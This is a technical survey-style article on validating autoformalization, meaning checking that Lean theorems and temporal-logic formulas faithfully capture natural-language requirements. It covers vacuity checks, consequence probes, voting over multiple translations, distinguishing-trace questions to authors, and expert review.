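A checker detects vacuous statements by trying to prove that their assumptions contradict one another. One problem in CombiBench, a combinatorics benchmark, involved the smallest period of a sequence, and its Lean version assumed that no smaller number was a period. But 0 counts as a period, since shifting a sequence by 0 places changes nothing. The assumptions were therefore contradictory, and a prover could prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics.

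Vacuous specifications have also caused problems outside mathematics. According to Goldweber and colleagues, the company Notional Finance found in January 2022 that a verified blockchain program would have let users spend the same money twice. Part of the program's specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed this.

Most of the checkers look for places where Lean's arithmetic differs from what a mathematician expects. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0, and both 2/0 and the real square root of −1 equal 0. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove b ≤ a from the assumptions and warns if it can't. The warning may be a false alarm, because b ≤ a may be assumed in a form the checker doesn't recognize. Filtering with a language model removed about a third of the warnings in ProverBench without losing any confirmed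 fault.

The audit produced 4,833 findings, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues have machine-checkable certificates for 398 of them. Half of these certified findings, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, which Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could cite them instead of proving anything. That is a serious flaw in a benchmark, but it does not mean that anyone translated a statement wrongly. Another 79 are counterexamples. The remaining thousands of findings are mostly warnings, including 1,518 about division by zero and 796 about subtraction. Because of this, and because versions of the same benchmark can repeat the same fault, the totals are not an error rate.

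False statements make benchmarks look harder than they are. The researchers corrected 20 problems with certified faults and gave both versions to two AI provers. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak make benchmarks look easier than they are, and none of these checkers tests for them directly. For example, a problem may ask for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. If the Lean statement contains only the inequality, the checkers don't flag it, because it is true and there is nothing wrong with its assumptions.

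An engineer can check the crossing rule for vacuity by asking a solver for a situation that meets the rule's condition. This can reveal the impossible condition, `v < 0`, even if the solver isn't given the fact that speeds are never negative. In that case, the solver might return v = −1, and a person who looks at the example will probably notice the typo.

Asking this question also helps catch the missing "always". The formula without it covers only the first moment of a trace, so if every trace starts with an empty crossing, p is false there. But the formulas that lack "stay stopped" or let the duty lapse early pass the check, because pedestrians use the crossing often enough that the rule's condition is frequently met.

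### Consequence probes in mathematics

A theorem about all continuous functions has no inputs and outputs to test. Mohammad and Sheikh suggest testing such a statement through its consequences. A language model reads the source text and proposes probes, which are other statements that should or should not follow from it. The system translates each probe into Lean, and a prover has 30 seconds to try to determine whether it follows from the candidate formula. The system can also test which probes imply the formula. To target likely mistakes, it makes faulty copies of the source using predefined edits, such as dropping an assumption, and asks the model for probes that distinguish each copy from the original.

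The method caught 89.6% of the planted faults, compared with 63% for the direct judge at the same rate of false alarms. Probes did best on swapped quantifiers (94%) and worst on wrong mathematical types (66%). On 384 actual model translations, the method agreed with experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.77 compared with 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The direct judge reached 0.58.

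These would be the best results for any automatic check of mathematical statements, but the reasoning behind them has a gap. Mohammad and Sheikh count a formula as faithful if it can be proved, using Lean's library, equivalent to a translation that competent mathematicians would accept. Any two proved theorems are equivalent in this sense, even "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes".

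Their example is the extreme value theorem, which says that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set, such as a closed interval, reaches its largest value at some point in the set. The faulty version says that for each point y in the set, there is some point x in the set where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is trivially true, because x can be y itself. Anything that follows from the real theorem is also true, so it follows from the trivial version too. A prover without limits would therefore get the same answer for both versions on every probe.

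The time limit can matter because a consequence may be easy to prove from the real theorem but hard to prove without it. Such cases must account for much of the result, because in the same test the prover proved about 59% of the faulty statements, so these were true theorems but not the intended ones. A better prover could make the method worse for faults of this kind, although Mohammad and Sheikh expect better provers to improve it.

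They also give an example of a fault that they mistakenly believe no probe can reveal. The source says that a homomorphism between groups is injective if it sends only the identity to the identity. The translation replaced groups with monoids, in which elements need not have inverses, and this made the statement false. For example, the map from the natural numbers under addition to {0, 1} under "or" that sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1 is a homomorphism. It sends only 0 to 0, but it is not injective because it sends both 1 and 2 to 1. A probe about this map would have exposed the fault.

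Probes are more reliable when the mistranslated statement is false. In another of their cases, the source says that a continuous function on a closed interval is uniformly continuous, and the translation left out "closed". A probe about the function 1/x between 0 and 1 refuted the translation, since that function is continuous there but not uniformly continuous. Such a probe is a counterexample suggested by a language model, and its result does not depend on how long the prover runs.

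## Comparing formalizations written independently

Unlike most tests, comparing several translations of the same sentence doesn't require anyone to supply the right answers. A model might translate the sentence ten times, and a solver then groups the equivalent formulas. Plurality voting accepts the largest group.

Comparing independent formalizations relies on correct translations agreeing with one another and wrong ones differing. Correct translations do agree, since all faithful formulas are equivalent however different they look. But wrong translations often agree too, depending on how the translators make mistakes.

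### Voting on competition problems

In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of vote for mathematical statements in Isabelle. They had noticed that GPT-4 often failed on its first attempt but succeeded on a later one. Allowing ten attempts instead of one raised the share of problems with at least one correct formalization by about 20 to 27 percentage points.

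In one example, the original problem is to multiply 6 by the recurring decimal 0.666…, which gives 4. In four attempts, GPT-4 wrote the decimal as 2/3 twice, as 0.66 once and as 0.6666 once. Only the two correct formalizations agree, so the vote selects them.

A prover first has to account for differences in notation, such as x and y in one version and a and b in another. For equations and inequalities, Li and colleagues add a variable α for the difference between the two sides. The statement "if x = 2/3 and y = 6, then xy = 4" becomes "if x = 2/3, y = 6 and α = xy − 4, then α = 0". The prover checks whether two statements have equivalent assumptions about α and equivalent conclusions. It compares assumptions and conclusions separately because any two true theorems, taken whole, imply each other.

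This rewriting discards so much that the prover treats the example as equivalent to the trivial statement 4 = 4, because the assumptions of both leave α = 0 as the only possibility. To catch such cases, Li and colleagues also translate each formula back into English and score the translation's similarity to the source text.

Asking GPT-4 to rank its own ten attempts produced correct formalizations for 37.5% of one set of problems and 32.9% of another. Voting raised these shares to 42.0% and 41.1%, and adding the similarity score raised them to 45.3% and 43.6%. Even with both methods, more than half of the selected statements were wrong, though the models are old.

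### Equivalence for solvers and in Lean

An SMT solver can look for a case where two formulas differ, but it may run out of time. For temporal formulas about finite traces, a program can in principle decide whether two formulas are equivalent. It turns each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it, and checks whether the two automata accept the same traces. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models write such formulas and uses the differences between their automata to guide the models toward a single formula. Its accuracy was 96.4% and 100% on the two most strictly filtered datasets. But once the models revise their formulas in response to these differences, their final agreement is no longer independent evidence.

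Lean's language is far richer, and no procedure can decide for every pair of statements whether they are equivalent. A prover must find a proof in each direction, and statements may be equivalent even if it fails. The same problem occurs in Isabelle. Li and colleagues found that their provers could not prove two versions of "2 divides 4ⁿ" equivalent, although they differed only in the spaces around a symbol, because Isabelle could not infer that both 4s were the same type of number. Such failures split correct translations into smaller groups, and a group of wrong translations may then win the vote.

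A powerful prover creates the opposite problem, because it can show that two unrelated theorems are equivalent by proving both. A useful comparison therefore needs a prover that is just strong enough to resolve differences in notation. This is harder to achieve as provers improve, unless the comparison restricts them to simple steps.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose each of two translations is right with probability p, independently of the other. Both are right with probability p², and then they agree. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². Let c be the chance that two wrong translations are wrong in the same way, so that they agree too. A right translation never agrees with a wrong one, so the probability that two agreeing translations are right is:

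```
P(right given agreement) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²c)
```

If a translator is right 40% of the time, two independent translations are both right with probability 0.16 and both wrong with probability 0.36. If two wrong translations match a quarter of the time, agreement raises the chance of being right from 40% to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.09), or 64%. If they match only 6% of the time, it rises to 88%.

A translation that agrees with another can also be less likely to be right than one chosen at random. This happens when c, the probability that two wrong translations agree, is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that a translation is right. At p = 0.4, wrong translations would have to agree more than two thirds of the time, but at p = 1/6 the threshold is only 20%.

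The formula also assumes that the two translations succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful because some requirements are harder than others. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of all requirements and always wrong on the other half. Its average is still 40%. With c at 0.25, matching translations are right 98% of the time for an easy requirement and never for a hard one. Somebody who sees two matching translations may not know whether the requirement is easy or hard.

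More translations do not necessarily help. As their number grows, the formula the model writes most often becomes more likely to win the vote, even if it is wrong.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Engineers had the same hope for programs long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978 and cost was a major obstacle, but language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with it again.

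The classic test is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986), in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each program then ran on a million random tests.

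Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave the right results on more than 99.9% of tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. Given their individual failure rates, independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, some programs used the angle at one of three points to check whether the points lie on a line. They do if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people get the same parts wrong. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

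They warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and two programs can share a failure without giving the same wrong output. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to distrust an untested assumption of independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing may not be able to justify the assumption at all for software that must almost never fail.

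Ten translations by the same language model are even less likely to be independent than programs written by 27 students. Using different models may not solve the problem, since Dai and colleagues cite evidence that different models' errors are also correlated.

### Two languages for one task

Dai and colleagues try to reduce shared mistakes by having a model write each specification in two formal languages. They call the pair contrapuntal, after musical counterpoint, in which independent melodies fit together.

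The languages are new for every task. A model writes ten formulas in ordinary logic, called seeds. A program then makes two languages by cutting the seeds into fragments, which become each language's building blocks. It uses a solver to choose the cuts so that no seed has the same structure in both languages. For "if p then q", one language might have a block "if p then …" with a gap for q, while the other has separate blocks for "if … then …", p and q. Because every block abbreviates a piece of ordinary logic, a solver can still compare formulas across the two languages.

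The model then writes ten formulas in each language, and the system accepts each formula that the solver proves equivalent to one in the other language. The model should be less likely to repeat a mistake if it cannot reuse the structure of its first answer.

The main example is HumanEval/135, an exercise in finding the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it. Of 30 formulas that the model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote directly, five were right. Eight made the same mistake of also accepting −1 for every list, so the wrong formula won the vote 8 to 5. Agreement between pairs is even more misleading, because eight formulas make 28 agreeing pairs and five make 10. With the two languages, the system accepted the right formula. Both languages contained blocks from the right seeds that allow −1 only when the list has no such position.

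Dai and colleagues compared their method with voting and with round trips, in which a model turns a formula into English and back. They used 161 tasks from HumanEval+ and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench, with three model settings. They counted a formula as right if it rejected no correct output in the tests and at least one wrong output from every mutant. The table averages the three settings and gives each task with an accepted formula equal weight.

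| Benchmark | Method | Tasks with an accepted formula | Accepted formulas that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Voting | 73.3% | 37.4% |
| | Round trip | 64.6% | 41.4% |
| | Two languages | 29.8% | 57.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | Voting | 48.8% | 22.7% |
| | Round trip | 52.0% | 20.1% |
| | Two languages | 8.8% | 47.8% |

Comparing the two languages gives better formulas but leaves most tasks without one. Multiplying the columns suggests that, out of 100 HumanEval+ tasks, voting would return roughly 27 right formulas and 46 wrong ones, while comparing the two languages would return roughly 17 right and 13 wrong. This is usually a good trade for verification, because an engineer can deal with a missing specification but may never notice a wrong one.

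Voting does badly partly because it always selects a formula, even when none is correct. Only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks had a correct formula among the seeds. A stricter vote, which accepted the largest group only if it contained most of the formulas, would also decline many of the tasks that voting gets wrong. So some of the advantage of using two languages may come from declining hard tasks.

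Dai and colleagues measured shared mistakes directly by taking pairs of wrong formulas and calculating the percentage that were equivalent, which estimates c. On HumanEval+, this percentage fell from 25.2% when both formulas were in ordinary logic to 21.9% when the pair had one formula in each new language. On LiveCodeBench, it fell from 10.1% to 5.7%.

These reductions are modest. The c values of 0.25 and 0.06 come from different benchmarks, so the experiment did not lower c from one to the other. On HumanEval+, about 36% of the formulas that models wrote directly were right. With p at 0.36, the observed fall in c raises the chance that two agreeing formulas are right from 56% to only 59%. On LiveCodeBench, where p was about 0.21, that chance rises from 41% to 55%. This calculation applies to a single pair, but the system looks for a match among up to 100 pairs, which gives wrong formulas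 many more chances to agree.

How well the comparison works depends on how the two languages are built. When Dai and colleagues built each language from a different half of the seeds, without controlling their structure, the share of accepted formulas that were correct fell by 15%, or by 34.5% when each task counted equally. Even with controlled structure, both languages come from the same seeds, and the same model writes in both. Knight and Leveson had noted a similar weakness in an earlier experiment, where one person wrote a specification in three languages and the independence was "syntactic only".

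In 39% of its 216 failures, the method accepted a wrong formula, and in most of those cases none of the seeds had been right. In the other 61% it accepted nothing. About half of these cases had valid formulas in both languages, but the solver could not prove any pair equivalent, often because it timed out.

### An ambiguity about the empty word

Disagreement can also reveal gaps in the task description. The task in HumanEval/154 is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description does not specify the result when the word to look for is empty. Mathematically, the empty word appears inside every word, so "true" is a reasonable answer, but a programmer might equally want "false".

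Of 22 valid formulas that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote directly, 13 formed a group that requires "true" and two formed a group that requires "false". A vote would have chosen "true", which matches the benchmark, and the question of which value to require would probably have gone unnoticed. In one of the two new languages, eight of ten formulas required "false", while all ten in the other required "true".

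The model's answers mostly agreed within each language but conflicted between languages, so a strong majority can reflect the language as much as the requirement. The conflict showed which case was unclear, but not which answer the user wanted. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the same idea to software requirements, treating non-equivalent formulas as a sign that a requirement is ambiguous.

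### When the vote picks the weaker rule

A vote treats all disagreements alike, but for a safety rule, a formula that is too weak is usually worse than one that is too strong. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives an example from Amazon's cloud service, a rule requiring all methods in a certain part of a web service to have logging enabled. A model wrote ten formulas for this rule, which fell into four groups.

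The four formulas in the largest group require every method to have logging, so they accept a configuration with no methods. A group of three also requires at least one method. The larger group's reading of "all" is fair, but on Amazon's cloud a configuration without logging counts as a violation. The weaker rule therefore won the vote 4 to 3, although the stronger one was intended.

Acar and Goldweber instead use a solver to arrange the formulas by strength. Their system starts with the strongest formulas that satisfy the rule. It moves to a weaker formula only if a language model judges that the extra cases the weaker formula allows still satisfy the rule. In the example, the extra case is a configuration with no methods, and the model does not approve it.

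The test covered 64 rules. For 44 of them all the formulas were equivalent, and the accuracy figures cover only the other 20. On five of those, voting chose a formula that was too weak. The new method never did this; it matched an expert's choice on 18 rules and chose a formula that was too strong on two. Asking the same model about each whole formula, without arranging the formulas by strength, led to a formula that was too weak on five rules and to no formula on six more, because the model rejected every candidate. The model seems to answer narrow questions about extra cases better than questions about whole formulas.

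The method still depends on the model's answers. A partial review of a larger set of 152 statements found three where the selected formula was too weak because the model had wrongly approved extra cases. For ten other statements, none of the available formulas was strong enough.

### Amazon's 99%

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a check based on repeated translation, called Automated Reasoning checks. Generally available since August 2025, it compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. AWS's main claim is in the title of its announcement *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses".

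An, Bayless and colleagues describe the service in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A model translates the policy into logical rules, which people can inspect and correct. Three models then separately translate each of the chatbot's answers into premises and conclusions. "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise that the visitor has $50 or more and the conclusion that entry is allowed. By default, all three translations must support the claim before a solver checks whether it follows from the rules.

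In the main test, the service checked each of 563 answers three times. About two thirds of the answers were valid. The table shows how many the service approved.

| Translations that must agree | Valid answers approved (of 1,131) | Invalid answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one translation made | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Two of three | 191 | 14 | 6.8% |
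| Three of three | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |

The paper reports 99.4% "soundness" for the strictest setting, meaning that 99.4% of all 1,689 decisions were not wrongful approvals. Every refusal counts as a success, even when the answer was valid, so a service that refused everything would score 100%. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, and the service recognized 15% of the valid answers, so the test does not support the claim about detecting correct responses.

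An and colleagues explain their choice by saying that their customers want to know how often a request will lead to a wrongful approval, and that a refused answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or on to a person. Limiting wrongful approvals is a sensible goal for a filter, but somebody who reads "99% accuracy" will probably expect 99% of approvals to be right, whereas 94% were right in the test.

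Requiring agreement reduced wrongful approvals from 27 to 10, but it also nearly halved total approvals. Randomly discarding approvals until the same number remained would have left about 14 wrongful ones. So most of the reduction came from approving less often, and only a small part came from using agreement to select correct translations.

The three translations also cover only the answer. All of them use the same formal version of the policy, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake in that version. People had not corrected the formal policies used in this test. In a small study of an airline's refund policy, wrongful approvals fell from 2 of 13 to none of 20 after people corrected the formal rules.

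### What comparison can find in the crossing rule

None of these experiments used the crossing rule, but they suggest that a comparison would be most likely to find careless slips in its translations. A model that drops "stay stopped" or types `v < 0` in one translation will probably not repeat the slip in the next. The solver will then return a trace on which the formulas differ, such as the one with the creeping vehicle.

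If the model treats the "always" operator as unnecessary, every sample will omit it and the vote will be unanimous, which makes the error harder to find. A different model might include the operator, but the evidence on shared errors makes that far from certain.

All four altered formulas are weaker than the intended one, so choosing the strongest candidate would give the right result whenever the intended formula is among the candidates. But it would give the wrong result if one of the candidates used an ordinary "until", which is too strong.

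A solver can only compare formulas that use the same terms, so somebody has to give every translator the same p and s. If the detector behind p misses wheelchair users, all the translations will have the same fault. Terms can also be missing, which *NeuroSTAR* names as the main limitation in formalizing driving laws.

The formula in which the duty lapses early is a fair reading of the sentence, so some translations may include `s and` and others may omit it. Which version is more common then depends on how models tend to interpret English, not on what the rule's author wanted. But the solver can find a case that the versions treat differently, in which a pedestrian runs across in two seconds and the vehicle never brakes.

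## Asking the author about cases where two readings differ

Judges, back-translations and votes all work from the words of a requirement. When the words have two reasonable readings, a formula for either reading matches them, and only the author can say which was meant. But an author who sees two formulas, or two careful paraphrases, may not notice a small difference between them. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found that even people who know temporal logic misjudge which traces satisfy a formula. It is better to find a case that one reading allows and the other forbids, describe it in plain words, and ask the author whether it should be allowed.

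### One question about the crossing rule

The two readings of the crossing rule differ when the pedestrian leaves within 3 seconds. On the strict reading, the vehicle must still stop. On the lenient one, a clear crossing ends the whole duty. The two formulas are:

```
strict:   always (p → eventually within 3 s (s and (s weak-until not p)))
lenient:  always (p → eventually within 3 s (s weak-until not p))
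```

They disagree on this trace:

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on crossing (p) | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Vehicle stopped (s) | no | no | no | no | no |

The strict formula rejects the trace because the vehicle is never at rest. The lenient formula accepts it because the crossing is clear from second 1, which satisfies `s weak-until not p` even though the vehicle never stops. The author can choose between the formulas without reading either, by answering one question: "A pedestrian steps onto the crossing and is off it a second later. The vehicle never stops. Is that allowed?" If the answer is no, the computer discards the lenient formula. If it is yes, the computer discards the strict one.

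### Finding the case

A program can find a trace on which two formulas differ by using the same automata that are used to check whether the formulas are equivalent. It runs the two automata side by side and looks for a trace that exactly one of them accepts. An SMT solver can do the same for traces up to a fixed length.

Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, mainly use a method that avoids building whole automata. It extends a trace one step at a time and rewrites each formula as a condition on the rest of the trace. If time advances in whole seconds, the search on the crossing rule goes like this:

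1. At second 0 a pedestrian is on the crossing and the vehicle is moving. Neither formula's inner condition is true yet, so both still require it to become true by second 3.
2. At second 1 the crossing is clear and the vehicle is still moving. This satisfies the lenient formula's inner condition, but the strict formula still requires a stop by second 3.
3. If the trace ended here, it would satisfy the lenient formula and violate the strict one, so the search is over.

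The search tries shorter traces first, so it returns one of the shortest, which isn't always the best one to show a person. Here the trace ends at second 1, and an author could fairly object that the vehicle still had two seconds to stop. Extending the trace past the deadline, as in the table, removes that objection.

### How many questions it takes

Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so k formulas with different meanings need at most k − 1 questions. A well-chosen trace eliminates more. Suppose the candidates are the intended crossing formula and the four altered ones. In one trace, the crossing is empty for two seconds, then somebody crosses in a single second, and the vehicle never stops. The intended formula and the one without "stay stopped" reject this trace, and the other three accept it. If the author says the trace should not be allowed, two candidates remain, and a second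 question, about the creeping vehicle, separates them.

Roy and Huang generate the candidates with a program that lists every formula up to a size limit, rather than with a language model. The program discards formulas that conflict with the author's answers so far and takes the smallest remaining one as its current guess. It then finds a trace on which the guess and another candidate give different results, and asks the author whether that trace is acceptable. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. When the guess was only that a delivery follows every pickup, the program asked about a trace with two pickups followed by one delivery. The answer "not acceptable" ruled out the guess.

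They tested this on 36 target formulas, with five runs for each. All 180 runs ended with a formula equivalent to the target on the traces that could occur. For the 20 targets that allowed arbitrary traces, the number of questions grew slowly:

| Size of target (operators and variables) | Formulas generated, on average | Questions, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 11.4 |
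| 5 | 56,000 | 15.7 |
| 6 | 536,000 | 18.6 |
| 7 | 3.9 million | 20.9 |

The counts include the ten initial questions, which were about random traces. The other 16 targets concerned simulated environments, such as a taxi that picks up and drops off passengers, and the questions covered only traces possible in those environments. These targets took 12.5 questions on average, including the first ten.

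The program has to keep asking until no rival differs from its guess. Another version compared the guess with only three rivals at a time and stopped when none of the three produced a question. It found the right formula in 64 to 100 of the 100 runs with arbitrary traces and in 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments, depending on the order in which it took the rivals. Testing each formula on 300 random traces exposed only 21 of the 135 wrong results in environments. Traces that separate two similar formulas can be very rare, so it helps to compute them.

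A program answered every question in place of a person by evaluating the target formula, so the answers were always right and never "I'm not sure". The program also had the size of the target to within one symbol. The crossing rule has far more than seven symbols when written in the logic used there, with the 3-second limit spelled out step by step, so listing every formula of that size is not feasible. An engineer could still use the same search on a few candidates from language models.

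### Questions about phrases and statements

Other systems ask the user about wording instead of cases. In *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), a language model shows which part of its formula came from which phrase. The user corrects the translation of a phrase, and the model translates the sentence again using that correction. One sentence required b to hold "in the next two steps" whenever a holds. The model translated this as exactly two steps later, but the expert who wrote the sentence meant at the same moment or one step later. After the phrase's translation was corrected, the model produced the right formula.

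Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate, at least nine of them ambiguous. The model translated 16 as the experts intended on its first attempt, and 31 after up to three rounds of corrections. But Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves and could check the results against the experts' formulas. The test therefore shows that someone who knows the right formula can steer the model to it, which is much easier than finding out what an author wants. Correcting part of a formula also takes some knowledge of temporal logic.

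In *ClarifySTL*, Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) put the questions in ordinary language. Their system covers signal temporal logic, which adds numerical values and time limits. It first asks for missing details, such as how far a signal should fall. If it then classifies the requirement as ambiguous, it generates several formulas, translates them back into English and asks about the differences. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) had already combined such questions with demonstrations of the desired behavior.

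Ten graduate students and researchers who knew the logic answered the questions in place of the requirements' authors. For vague or ambiguous requirements, the final formulas were right 91.5% to 98.4% of the time, depending on the dataset and the type of defect. The questions were meant to remove the ambiguity, but when two people answered questions about the same requirement, the resulting formulas matched in only 87.2% of cases.

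A clear answer can also get lost afterwards. In the main example from Fang and colleagues, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 at some point between 10 and 150 seconds, a signal x₂ must decrease "for the next 30 seconds". The user explains that x₂ should fall by 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. A model then writes a formula that amounts to:

```
(eventually between 10 and 150 s, x₁ > 0.2) → (always between 0 and 30 s, x₂ < 0.5)
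```

This formula counts the 30 seconds from the beginning of the trace, and it requires x₂ to be below 0.5 rather than to fall by 0.5. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula still restricts x₂ only during the first 30 seconds. An answer about a trace avoids this problem because a computer applies it directly to the candidate formulas, without a model having to translate it.

For mathematics, Blanchet and colleagues describe when PaperFormalizer asks the author about a reading and when it infers one. If it can infer a reading from the context, it adopts that reading and lists it as a clarification, which the author can edit or remove. It stops to ask only if the text does not settle the meaning. On a statistics paper with seven results, it listed 94 clarifications and raised four further points for the authors to settle, such as whether a certain constant may depend on the sample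 size. Few authors would want to answer 98 questions, so the tool has to infer some readings. But a wrong inference among the 94 goes uncorrected unless an author notices it in the list. PaperFormalizer's developers have reported results for three papers, all of which they wrote themselves.

### Readings that nobody proposed

These methods can choose only among the readings they have. If a model leaves "always" out of every candidate formula for the crossing rule, no two candidates will differ over it, so the author will never get a question about it. The author may answer every question correctly and still end up with the wrong formula.

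Microsoft's TiCoder gives some idea of how often the right candidate is missing. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the method, which works on programs instead of formulas. A language model writes many programs and tests for a request. TiCoder picks the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, asks the user whether the test is right, and discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

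Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues tested this in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) on 427 short Python tasks, using simulated answers that were always correct. GPT-4-turbo's first program was right for 69.8% of the tasks, and five yes-or-no answers raised this to 83.1%. But for 13% of the tasks, none of the model's 100 programs was right, so no number of answers could have helped. Newer models would presumably do better on such tasks.

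Narrowing the candidates too early has the same effect. Roy and Huang also let the simulated author give hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery", and searched the formulas that fit the hint first. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Incorrect hints reduced the number of successful runs with arbitrary traces from 100 out of 100 to between 58 and 74, depending on the type of hint. The program searched other formulas only if none that fit the hint agreed with all the answers, and often a wrong formula that fit the hint agreed with them all. Hints that changed only the order of the search did not cause this drop.

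An engineer can reduce this risk by adding altered versions of each candidate, for example one with "always" and one without. The author should also be able to reject the question. A sensible author, asked about the pedestrian who is gone after a second, might reply that it depends on how far away the vehicle was. Neither formula mentions distance, so that reply means both formulas are wrong and the rule needs another variable.

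### Authors who are undecided or mistaken

The author may not have a settled view either. Somebody who has never thought about very short crossings will decide when asked, and the answer may depend on how the question describes the case. Asking the author is still better than letting a model decide, as long as the author can answer "I don't know". TiCoder accepts "undefined" and then discards nothing, but Roy and Huang's program requires a yes or no for every trace.

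Mathematicians can be in a similar position. Five of the seven results in the statistics paper that PaperFormalizer checked did not hold as printed. For one of them, it constructed an example in which the paper's formula gives 3/2 but the quantity the formula describes is 3/4. The authors had meant the printed claim, so asking what they meant would not have helped. They had to decide what to claim instead, and accepted a version with additional assumptions.

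People also make mistakes about cases. Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers, most of them PhD students, three tasks that each asked them to find the one correct program among five. Participants succeeded 40% of the time without help and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to supply the tests' outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than having no help. One test asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3 instead of 0, while everyone who was shown 0 accepted it. People might accept a wrong proposal just as readily, though on another task every participant rejected the wrong outputs they saw.

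*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding et al., 2026) compared two kinds of question with 18 computer science students. One kind asked for the correct output for a particular table, data file or photo. The other described a situation and offered a few possible outcomes. For a program that blurs every face but Alice's, the second kind of question describes three people and asks whose faces should stay visible. Participants answered 64.1% of the questions about particular inputs correctly and 88.5% of the multiple-choice ones. Both studies suggest that people are better at recognizing the right outcome than at producing it, which favors asking whether a trace is acceptable. But participants in both worked from someone else's task description, so some errors may be misreadings that a real author would not make.

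A single wrong answer eliminates the intended formula, so errors matter more as the number of questions grows. An author with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would answer 16 questions without an error only 44% of the time. Roy and Huang leave noisy answers to future work.

One question is enough to choose between two readings, but a second takes little effort and guards against a wrong answer. After judging the one-second crossing, the author of the crossing rule could judge one in which the pedestrian takes two seconds and the vehicle again never stops. The strict formula rejects both traces, and the lenient formula accepts both. If each answer had an independent 11.5% chance of being wrong, as in the multiple-choice test, both would be wrong about 1% of the time. The two answers would conflict another 20% of the time, and the engineer would know to ask again.

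## Review by experts

The author of a rule can judge only the cases that somebody thinks to ask about. A person who can read the formula may notice a missing "always" without being asked, even if every candidate formula lacks it. Some of the most careful projects in formal mathematics therefore have people read each statement before anyone relies on it.

### What a reviewer has to read

A reviewer of a Lean theorem can skip the proof, because the kernel has already checked it. The reviewer still needs to read the statement, the definitions it uses, the definitions behind those, and any axioms the proof assumes. For `gm_le_am`, the theorem about square roots and averages, a reviewer would read the two-line statement and then, in principle, Lean's definitions of real numbers, square roots and division.

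In practice hardly anyone rereads the Mathlib definitions that a statement uses, because the Mathlib community has already reviewed them. Thousands of theorems can rely on that one round of review. The reviewer of a new statement still has to know how the definitions behave in unusual cases, such as the square root of a negative number. The assumptions of `gm_le_am` rule out that case.

Mathlib does not yet cover most current research. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) rated by difficulty the main theorems of all 207 papers that this leading journal published from 2020 to mid-2026. For 40 papers, Mathlib already had every definition needed to state the theorem. But 130 papers got one of the three hardest ratings, and the hardest means that writing the definitions would be a major research project. Anyone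 reviewing such a statement would have to read the new definitions too, as with the 10,000 lines behind the Hodge conjecture.

Short test lemmas make new definitions easier to review. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) describe the Google DeepMind library that contains the two versions of Erdős's problem 124. They encourage contributors to add small proved facts about each new definition. A definition of prime numbers, for example, might come with proofs that 7 is prime and 1 is not. A reviewer can check these facts without working through the definition symbol by symbol. Such facts make up 36% of the library's 7,559 statements.

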